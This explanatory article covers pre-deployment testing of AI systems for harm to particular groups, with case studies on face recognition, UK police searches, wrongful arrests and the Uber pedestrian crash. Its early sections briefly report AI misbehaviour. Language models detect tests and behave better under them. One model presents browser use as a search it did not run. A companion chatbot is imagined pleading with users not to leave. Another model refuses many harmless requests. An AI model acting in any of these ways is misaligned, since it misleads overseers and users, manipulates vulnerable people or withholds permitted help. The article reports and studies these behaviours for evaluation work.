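# Testing AI systems for harm to specific groups before release, and why failures are often found only after a tragedy

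## What is tested before an AI system is released

Pre-deployment evaluation is any test of an AI system before its release. Developers run these tests on chatbots, face and speech recognition software, and programs that select hospital patients for extra care. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when deciding whether a system may be released.

A system that passes its tests can still work badly for some of the people it affects. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) observe in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* that developers too often learn of such gaps only after release, and even after people have been harmed. In the best-known cases, researchers found the gaps by comparing how a system already on sale or in use worked for different groups. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists such studies of speech recognition,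 of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and of a program that chose patients for extra care. Developers may run similar comparisons before release and keep the results to themselves, so the public record probably undercounts the gaps caught in time.

The people at risk in such cases form a subgroup of the affected population, meaning they share a trait such as age, sex, skin tone, language, disability or state of health. Some kinds of test can reveal more about a subgroup than others.

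### From fixed prompts to the first live users

Testing usually starts with an offline evaluation, in which the developer runs the system on a fixed set of prompts or records, with no live users, and scores the output. A standard set that many developers share is called a benchmark. Automated tests of this kind are cheap and fast enough to repeat after every small change, as Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). If each record is labeled with the person's age or skin tone, the same run can produce a score for each subgroup as well as an overall score.

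Chatbot safety testers tend to pick prompts that are difficult or likely to provoke a bad answer. This helps them find failures, but it gives a poor estimate of how often failures happen in ordinary use. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also often tell a test from a real conversation, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked a model to sort conversations into tests and real use. It recognised at least 98.9% of the conversations from each set of standard tests and mistook about 5% of real ones for tests.

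The same team has developed the newest form of offline evaluation. They take past conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and let the new model write the next reply. A grading model counts the bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. For kinds of forbidden content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately hard prompts. But one misbehaviour, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast.

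The forecast can also miss harm to a subgroup, because Williams and colleagues sample evenly from all eligible conversations and publish aggregate rates, which average over users and give a small group little weight. The sample can miss rare failures too, since one that happens once in 10 million conversations has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail, and they adapt to what they find, which a fixed set of prompts cannot do. The testers may be experts, members of the public or other AI models. *Reality Check* (2025), a proposal for new ways of evaluating AI, treats public red teaming as a complement to the work of experts. A red team can prove that a system is able to harm a member of some group, but its examples do not show how often such harm occurs. The *International AI Safety Report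 2026* (2026) warns that risks are not necessarily low when a red team finds none, because teams with little access or few resources often miss flaws.

What a red team finds depends heavily on who is on it and what they have been told to look for. Red teams often work from a list of risks and a description of how harm might come about. These documents guide which user groups the team considers, according to *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations. A group missing from them will probably go untested. The testers' backgrounds also matter. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. That experiment concerned stereotypes, but a team with no knowledge of teenagers or psychiatric crises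 might similarly miss a dangerous reply.

Expert testing is meant to supply that knowledge. Doctors, teachers or social workers try the system and judge its replies, and they may spot advice that sounds right to a layperson but is wrong for a particular patient. Their time is expensive, so they review far fewer replies than an automated grader. Developers also tend to bring them in late. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University told the National Academies workshop that domain experts often have no part in deciding what to measure, which leads to misleading evaluations. At the same event, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind said the addictive properties of chatbots are hard to measure but worth measuring, and suggested studying such harms through surveys, interviews and laboratory sessions with users.

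Live users enter with the A/B test. The developer gives the new version to a random share of them and compares their behaviour with that of people on the old version. Since chance decides who gets which, the developer can put a reliable difference between the two sets of people down to the new version. The usual result is a single average effect. Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi (2025), in *Beyond ATE*, point out that a positive average can conceal people whom the change harms, such as newcomers whom a new feature confuses while it helps experienced users. In their notation, f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the average outcomes for people with traits x under the old and the new version, and the effect on those people is

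Δ(x) = f₂(x) − f₁(x).

An ordinary A/B test measures the average difference between two versions across all users. Suppose the new version raises a satisfaction score by 2 points for 90% of users and lowers it by 8 points for the other 10%. The average still rises by 1 point (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8). To find the loss, the developer has to know which users are in the 10%. A standard trial also raises an ethical problem, because many people stay on the worse version until the end. If the new version is dangerous, the developer finds out by exposing people to the danger.

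In a staged release, the system goes first to a limited set of users and then to more, so the developer can withdraw or repair it while few people depend on it. Daniel Ho of Stanford University told the National Academies workshop that slower rollouts also leave room for randomised tests in small populations. A staged release helps a subgroup only if its members are among the early users, so a chatbot that goes first to paying adults will yield no evidence about children.

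### Comparing groups

In a disaggregated evaluation, the tester reports results separately for each group of people, not only as one average. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes the standard method. The tester splits the test set by group and calculates the chosen measure separately for each part. For a speech recogniser, the measure might be the share of words it gets wrong.

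For a system that answers yes or no, two measures matter most. The false negative rate is the share of true "yes" cases that the system marks "no". The false positive rate is the share of true "no" cases that it marks "yes". The table shows results for a hypothetical classifier that reads chat messages and is meant to mark those whose writer is in danger.

| | Adults | Teenagers |
| --- | --- | --- |
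| Messages from writers in danger | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, marked "no danger" | 10 | 37 |
| Messages from writers not in danger | 900 | 900 |
| Of these, marked "danger" | 45 | 18 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 37% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 2% |
| Accuracy (share of all messages marked correctly) | 94.5% | 94.5% |

The classifier misses nearly four times as many teenagers in danger as adults, but its accuracy is the same for both groups because it raises fewer false alarms about teenagers. Splitting the results by group therefore reveals the problem only if the tester also counts missed cases and false alarms separately.

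Developers publish few comparisons by group. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each for detail on seven topics, including bias and unequal performance, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The method probably explains part of this gap, because the researchers searched for outside studies topic by topic, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every topic it left out. The method less easily explains why reporting on bias declined over time. An employee of one commercial developer told the researchers that bias is "not a priority right now". The scores reflect only what was published, and a company may test more than it reports.

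Even a developer willing to test a general-purpose model may not know what to compare. Someone testing a hospital program knows who the patients are and what a correct output would be, but the developer of a model that other companies will build into tutoring software, customer service and companion apps doesn't know who the users will be or which outputs will be correct. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that the company supplying the model study how its design choices affect different groups, and that the company putting the model into a product test it there, because that company is closer to the users.

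### Unequal error and group-specific danger

Comparing results between groups is the right way to test for unequal error, where a system makes more mistakes for one group than for another. If a speech recogniser has a word error rate of 20% for one group of speakers, the recordings might have been noisy. But if the rate is 10% for everyone else on similar recordings, something is wrong with the recogniser.

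Some systems harm one group without treating it any differently. A companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or lover, might flirt with its users and plead with them to stay whenever they try to leave. It might do this just as often with a man of forty as with a girl of thirteen. A disaggregated evaluation would find equal rates, although the behaviour is far more dangerous for the girl. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) defines a single reply as a group-specific danger if it is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group of users.

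One test measures how often models refuse requests that are harmful for the particular person asking. It pairs such requests with 157 user profiles, mostly describing medical conditions and criminal records. Across 18 models, the average refusal rate was 18.6%, and the highest was 63.8%. The score counts only refusals, so a model that answered carefully and added a warning could still fail. The model with the highest score also refused about three in ten requests that were harmless for the person asking. All of these models are now old, so the scores are dated.

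*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) shows how an ordinary safety test overlooks danger to vulnerable users. The researchers collected answers from three leading models to common questions about health and money, and had another language model rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. When the rating model had no information about the user, the answers averaged about 5, "safe". When it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers fell to about 3, "somewhat unsafe". For users of low vulnerability, they stayed at 5 or 6. A tester who knows nothing about the user is in effect testing for an average person. The researchers then added up to five facts about the user to the question itself, as a real person might, but this did not close the gap. They did not formally check the rating model against human experts, so the direction of the effect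 is more reliable than its size.

Group-specific danger therefore needs its own safety test. Someone who knows the group has to identify which behaviour is dangerous for its members. The tester must then check how the system responds to such users and set a limit on that behaviour, regardless of how the system treats anyone else. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is unacceptable even if it encourages everyone equally. The safety frameworks that large AI developers publish do little to prompt such tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own, and only a minority cover discrimination at scale or the sexual exploitation of children.

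### Where a developer can catch the harm

Madaio and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten product teams at three technology companies, and found that they had trouble choosing measures, identifying the groups that mattered and collecting data. Seven of the teams attended two workshops on planning a disaggregated evaluation. The researchers encouraged them to go on with the planning in the weeks between, and none did. Those difficulties come early in a longer path, on which a developer can catch either kind of harm, or miss it, at six points:

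1. The choice of groups. A group that nobody names gets neither a score nor a safety test of its own.
2. The collection of cases. With too few cases from a group, chance can hide a serious fault.
3. The choice of measure. Time spent with a chatbot is easy to count, and a lonely child may spend a great deal of it.
4. The test conditions. A reply to one question in a laboratory may differ from a reply after weeks of conversation.
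5. The release decision. A bad result protects people only if someone is able and willing to act on it.
6. Monitoring. After release, complaints and incident reports have to reach people who can recognise that the same group keeps turning up in them.

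## How an average score hides a group that does badly

The simplest result of a pre-deployment evaluation is one error rate for everyone in the test. That rate is a weighted average. If group g supplies a share w_g of the test cases, and the system gets a fraction e_g of them wrong, the overall error rate is

E = Σ w_g × e_g = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

Suppose 95% of the cases come from a group with an error rate of 1%, and 5% come from a group with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. An update then halves the larger group's rate to 0.5% and raises the smaller group's to 25%. The overall rate falls to 0.475% + 1.25% = 1.725%, so a developer who watches only the average will think the system has improved. In 20,000 cases, the update prevents 95 errors in the larger group and adds 50 in the smaller group.

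With these shares, a gain of one percentage point for the larger group cancels a loss of 19 points for the smaller one. The average also puts only a loose limit on a group's error rate, and the limit is looser for smaller groups. Since no error rate can be below zero, a group's rate cannot exceed E / w_g, which is 1.95% / 0.05 = 39% for the smaller group here.

The weights are each group's share of the test set, which can differ from its share of the people the system will affect. If only 1% of the test cases came from the smaller group, the original system would score 1.19% instead of 1.95%, which looks better even though its performance for each group would be the same.

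### Gender Shades and groups defined by two traits

*Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known demonstration of the problem. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. The standard sets of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labeled each portrait by sex and skin tone. The table gives the error rates they found.

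| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

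Darker-skinned women are an intersectional group, one defined by two or more traits. All three programs did worse on them than on women in general or on darker-skinned people in general. This can happen because the error rate for everyone who shares one trait is itself an average. Face++ got 16.5% of darker-skinned people wrong, but that figure combines error rates of 0.7% for the men and 34.5% for the women. A tester who split the results only by skin tone would have concluded that the program had trouble with darker-skinned men, when it did about as well on them as on lighter-skinned men.

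These results are out of date because the companies replaced the programs long ago. People also often cite them as evidence about face recognition, which means working out whether two photographs show the same person. Guessing someone's sex is a separate task, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*.

### One threshold, different error rates

Face recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two such lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold that the operator has chosen, the software reports a match. When the photographs show different people, that match is a false positive. For group g and threshold T, the false positive rate is

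FPR_g(T) = P(score ≥ T | two different people from group g).

Most operators apply the same threshold to everyone. But if strangers in one group tend to get higher similarity scores than strangers in another, a larger share of their scores will cross it. For example, strangers' scores might follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on 0.4 in group A and on 0.5 in group B. A threshold of 0.7 is then three standard deviations above the centre for group A, which gives a false positive rate of 0.13%. For group B it is only two standard deviations above, which gives a rate of 2.3%, about 17 times as high.

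Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts the rates to 0.003% and 0.13%. Both groups are much safer, but the ratio between their rates has grown to about 43, so a ratio between groups means little without the rates.

Grother and colleagues criticise the many academic studies that set a separate threshold for each group, so that all groups have the same false positive rate, and then compare how many true matches the software misses. This hides the gap in false positive rates that a real system with one threshold would have.

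### What NIST found in 2019 and finds now

Grother and colleagues work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. For their 2019 study, they ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were mugshots, photos from visa and immigration applications, and pictures taken at the US border.

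False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False negative rates (missed matches) usually differed by less than a factor of 3. In the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had higher false positive rates than men, and children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults. In US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates.

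Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the faces developers train on, and that developers can reduce it.

NIST has continued testing, and the software has improved a great deal. In his June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother described hiding a 2004 portrait of himself among photographs of 12 million other people. Current algorithms ranked it first even when he searched with a picture taken from the side. But gaps between groups remain. Grother also showed results for one algorithm at a single threshold, with a nominal rate of 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. When the algorithm compared two different men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about 4 per 100,000 if both were born in Poland, about 65 if both were born in Ghana, and about 63 if both were born in Vietnam. In September 2026, Singal reported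 in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the ranking of the best algorithms had changed in NIST's latest results, while the differences between groups persisted.

Defenders of the technology reply that the best algorithms show only small gaps. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Washington think tank ITIF, makes this case with NIST's 2019 data. When each algorithm was set to a false positive rate of 0.01% for white men, more than half of the 17 most accurate had rates of 0.03% or lower for Black men, Asian men and white women. At another threshold, seven of the top algorithms showed no difference between these four groups. Neither comparison includes Black women. For searches of a large database, however, Grother and colleagues also reported that some highly accurate algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. *New NIST Study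 Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) repeats a finding from NIST's summary that the most equitable algorithms in a search of 1.6 million mugshots were also among the most accurate.

The reply is right about some of the software a police force could buy, but whether it is right about the software a force actually uses depends on the version, the threshold and the photographs. Grother's conditions for a successful search include a recent leading algorithm, a reasonably clear image and a photograph of the right person in the database. Even when these are met, he lists demographics among the caveats. Police in Britain failed to meet several of these conditions at once.

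### The UK police database

Police across the UK use the Police National Database to identify people in pictures from security cameras, phones and doorbells. The software compares each picture with about 19 million photographs taken in police custody. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the software uses a 2020 version of an algorithm from the company Cognitec, which has updated the algorithm several times since.

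The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a disaggregated evaluation of this algorithm. The laboratory, the UK's counterpart of NIST, photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets. It then searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteer's own photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914, in which any match above the threshold was a false positive.

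With no threshold, the software ranked the correct person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, and its results hardly differed between groups. The gaps between groups appeared in the searches for people who were not in the database. The table shows how often those searches produced a false positive at four thresholds, and how often the software found people who were in the database.

| | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
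| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positives, everyone | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Correct matches found, everyone | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

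At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false positive rate is 2.7%, but the rate for Black women is 9.9%. Splitting the results by ethnicity alone gives 5.5% for Black people, and splitting them by sex alone gives 3.8% for women. A tester who saw only these figures would not know that about one in ten pictures of Black women leads to the wrong person, or that the rate for Black men is only 0.4%. The figure for Black women comes from 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so it is imprecise, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

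The rates in real police work could be higher. Every additional photograph in a database is another chance for a false match, and the real database is about a hundred times as large as the one in the test. The volunteers' pictures were also mostly sharp and well framed, unlike many stills from security cameras.

A false match harms the person whose custody photograph the software returns, who may become a suspect. To estimate who would be falsely matched, the laboratory adjusted its results to reflect the mix of people police arrest. Black women made up about 1% of arrests but, at a threshold of 0.70, 9% of the false matches at the top of the results. White men made up 69% of arrests and 29% of those false matches. These estimates come from a database with equal numbers in each group, unlike the real database.

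At a threshold of 0.90 the test produced no false positives, but the software then missed more true matches. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. Software from the Japanese company NEC did better. In 2023 the laboratory tested it for two police forces and found no statistically significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6, Computer Weekly reported. Companies use different threshold scales, so 0.6 for NEC's software is not comparable with 0.6 for the first software.

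### What the police did with the result

The public learned of the bias in December 2025, but police chiefs had known for over a year. Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to report what happened in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In September 2024 the chiefs learned that the laboratory had found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the order because forces had complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

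The police had good reason to consider how many correct matches they would lose, but that drop doesn't measure this. Some of the lost matches would have pointed to the right person and some to an innocent one, and the published figures do not separate them. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 percentage points of the correct matches. The fall in the field may have been much steeper because poor pictures give low scores even when the match is right, because many of the discarded matches were wrong, or both. The police would have had to follow up a sample of the discarded matches to find out.

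The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. But the Home Office did state that, at the police's setting, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, that rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. If the Home Office took its figure from that test, the police were using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%.

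According to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data protection regulator was also unaware of the bias until the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police about their use of data.

In its public response, the Home Office said that trained staff check every possible match and that investigators must seek other evidence before acting. It had also bought a new algorithm and planned to try it in police work in early 2026. Independent testers found that this algorithm could run at settings with no significant differences between groups. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces were using the existing system.

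The inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that human review was an unreliable safeguard, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of *The Guardian*'s coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on a match without enough further checks. Staff had also searched with blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces. The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software.

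A week before the inspectors reported, the government announced plans for an independent watchdog and new laws on police use of facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

As of November 2025, no British force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the national database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. This is weak reassurance, because the inspectors later found that forces did not always record their searches, and a person who became a suspect through a false match might never learn why.

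### Wrongful arrests after a face match

Some American cases are better documented. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, for a 2018 theft of watches from a shop. He was innocent, and they held him for about 30 hours. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him in a lawsuit, the case began with a poor-quality still from the shop's security video. The Michigan State Police ran a face search on it, and the software returned an old driving licence photograph of him.

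The algorithm made that error. The search report included a warning that the result was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. The investigators then failed too, by showing a line-up of six photographs, including his, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person. The contractor picked him out, and the police obtained a warrant.

New York police made a similar mistake in 2025, *The New York Times* reported that August. A woman had told them that a delivery worker exposed himself to her in Manhattan. A face search on grainy video returned several possible matches, including Trevis Williams, and she chose his picture from a photo line-up. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data placed him about 12 miles away. The police arrested him anyway. He spent more than two days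 in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

Both men are Black, but neither arrest proves that an unequal error rate was to blame. In many investigations the police use no threshold and ask for a fixed number of the closest faces. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. Grother and colleagues note that the false positive rate is then 100% for all groups, and that the outcome depends on the people who review the list. Some groups can still appear on the list more often than others. When the National Physical Laboratory ran its searches without a threshold, using equal numbers of pictures from each of the six groups, 20% of the wrong people ranked first were Black women and 13% were white men. With a threshold of 0.70, the figures were 37% and 4%.

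A line-up is a poor way to check a face match. The software has already found someone who looks like the culprit, so a witness who picks the closest resemblance may repeat the software's mistake. Evidence that does not depend on the face, such as height or a phone's location, is a better test. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face search alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

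## Which groups are tested, and how testers know who belongs to them

A disaggregated evaluation gives results only for the groups its designers chose. The studies of face software compared people by sex, skin tone, age and country of birth. A tester of self-driving cars could use the same categories and still leave out people the car is likely to hit.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that point. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to work out what the software had done.

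The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, but the software then had trouble predicting where she would go. It sorted each detected object into one of four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and based its prediction partly on the class. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated an object classed as "other" as stationary. The table shows how the software classified Herzberg.

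| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
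| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it ignored the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily across the road. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. The software then held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The car hit her at 39 mph.

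The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB says the software's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assign a likely destination to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, but only if it had continually classified them as pedestrians, which was difficult with a woman pushing a bicycle.

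Testers can name groups that no census lists, such as people who cross the road away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in one day along that stretch of road, and the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. A tester who had thought of this group could have tested the cars by pulling a dummy with a bicycle across a closed road.

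Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, then replayed the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that the new version would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it had already studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the new version would handle other unusual pedestrians.

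The group's omission was only one cause of Herzberg's death. The safety operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. Its system also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulations of the crash that assumed ideal sensors. The NTSB also described Herzberg's crossing as unsafe and possibly affected by drug use.

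### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Researchers can test the software that a self-driving system uses to find people in camera images by running it on street photographs. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) found that detectors' precision scores were 4 to 10% higher for lighter-skinned pedestrians than for darker-skinned ones. But their main test set contained only 100 darker-skinned people, and they calculated that they would need thousands to confirm a gap of five points.

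The researchers also had trouble deciding who belonged to which group. When the people in the pictures were small, even the same annotator labeled the same person differently at different times. They therefore dropped everyone who took up fewer than 10,000 pixels. This made the labels more reliable but removed the more distant pedestrians, who are harder to detect.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. Two annotators judged from appearance whether each person was male or female, and child or adult. The table shows the share of people missed, averaged over the eight detectors.

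| | All images | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. Faster RCNN, one of the two best at finding adults, missed 5% of them and 26% of children. An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found that detectors did clearly worse on children. Of the 20,115 people with an age label in Li and colleagues' images, only 591 were children, so the overall miss rate across the eight detectors would be about 24.3%, barely above the adult rate.

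Detectors probably miss children more often because children take up less of the picture, so the image contains less detail about them. Sharper cameras or more training pictures of small figures might help.

The skin-tone results do not confirm the earlier finding. The average gap was not statistically significant, and three of the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. Because Li and colleagues used skin-tone labels from the 2019 study, the disagreement probably comes from the choice of detectors and measures.

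Newer work has looked at groups that a demographic list would leave out. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities and grouped them by posture. The pictures came with each person's joint positions and the direction they faced, so a program could assign the groups without anyone guessing at age or race. At one common setting, the detectors missed an average of 22% of pedestrians. They missed people seen from the side 3 percentage points more often than people facing the car, and 6 points more often than people facing away. A person crossing the road in front of a car usually appears side-on. The detectors with the lowest overall miss rates generally had smaller gaps.

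These are research detectors working on single pictures. A self-driving car also uses radar or laser sensors and tracks people over time, so a miss rate of 40% does not mean that a car would miss 40% of children.

Tests of cars on sale come closer to real danger, and they have found another group at risk, people in reflective clothing such as road workers. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, varied the street lighting and the pedestrian's clothing. The cars were 2023 models from Honda, Mazda and Subaru, Automotive Dive reported. Reflective clothing can make a person harder for some emergency braking systems to recognise, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a summary from the insurers' institute behind the study. In tests by the American motoring group AAA,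 the share of night-time collisions that cars avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. But high-visibility clothing could improve a car's response at night or stop it from detecting the person at all, depending on the system.

A car could detect all pedestrians equally well and still be less likely to stop for some of them, so comparing detection alone is not enough. Human drivers yield to pedestrians differently depending on race and gender. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests whether language models that make driving decisions do the same.

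### How product teams choose groups

Few product teams start from scratch and ask who might be hurt. In workshops held by Madaio and colleagues, every team named far more groups than one evaluation could cover. Teams debated which groups to put first more than any other part of the exercise.

Several participants wanted to start with the groups that a failure would harm most. But many teams had no regular way to talk to the people affected, so they would have to guess at the harm. Some proposed multiplying the estimated harm by the number of users in the group, which puts small groups at a disadvantage. If a failure is ten times as harmful to members of a group that makes up 1% of users as to members of a group that makes up 50%, the larger group still scores five times as high.

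Other participants preferred groups they already had data on, or whose problems would be easy to fix. One team suggested speakers of British English for these reasons, though language software serves other groups worse. Teams also considered how a failure would look in a newspaper or on social media, which favours people who know how to publicise a complaint.

Business priorities also shaped the choice. One manager described ranking languages in tiers, mostly by business opportunity, and often starting with English for the United States and Canada. Another team was building fraud detection software for money-transfer companies. The team let its customers define the best measure of performance, and one member said they "gave in to the commercial point of view". People whose payments the software might wrongly flag as fraudulent took no part in the discussion.

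When teams could not consult outsiders, they relied on their own experience, and several considered testing on data from fellow employees. One participant objected that such data would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us".

Small groups, speakers of less profitable languages and people who don't pay for the product can be left off a list drawn up this way. Children who use a chatbot meant for adults would probably rank low too, because the company doesn't count them as customers, may hold little data about them and has no one their age on the team. The newspaper test would put them near the top, but participants often took their examples from failures that had already made the news.

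The study is small, and most of its teams worked on language software. Participants volunteered, so they may care more about fairness than their colleagues. Some of them asked for a company-wide list of groups that every team would have to consider. This would save each team from starting from scratch, but the researchers note that it would be hard to write a list that suits every product and country. A general list would also probably leave out people pushing bicycles across a road.

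### Searching for groups that nobody has named

Software can automatically search for groups that an AI system fails more often. The simplest method, often called slicing, splits the test records by each trait already recorded in them and by combinations of those traits, then calculates the error rate in every slice and lists the worst.

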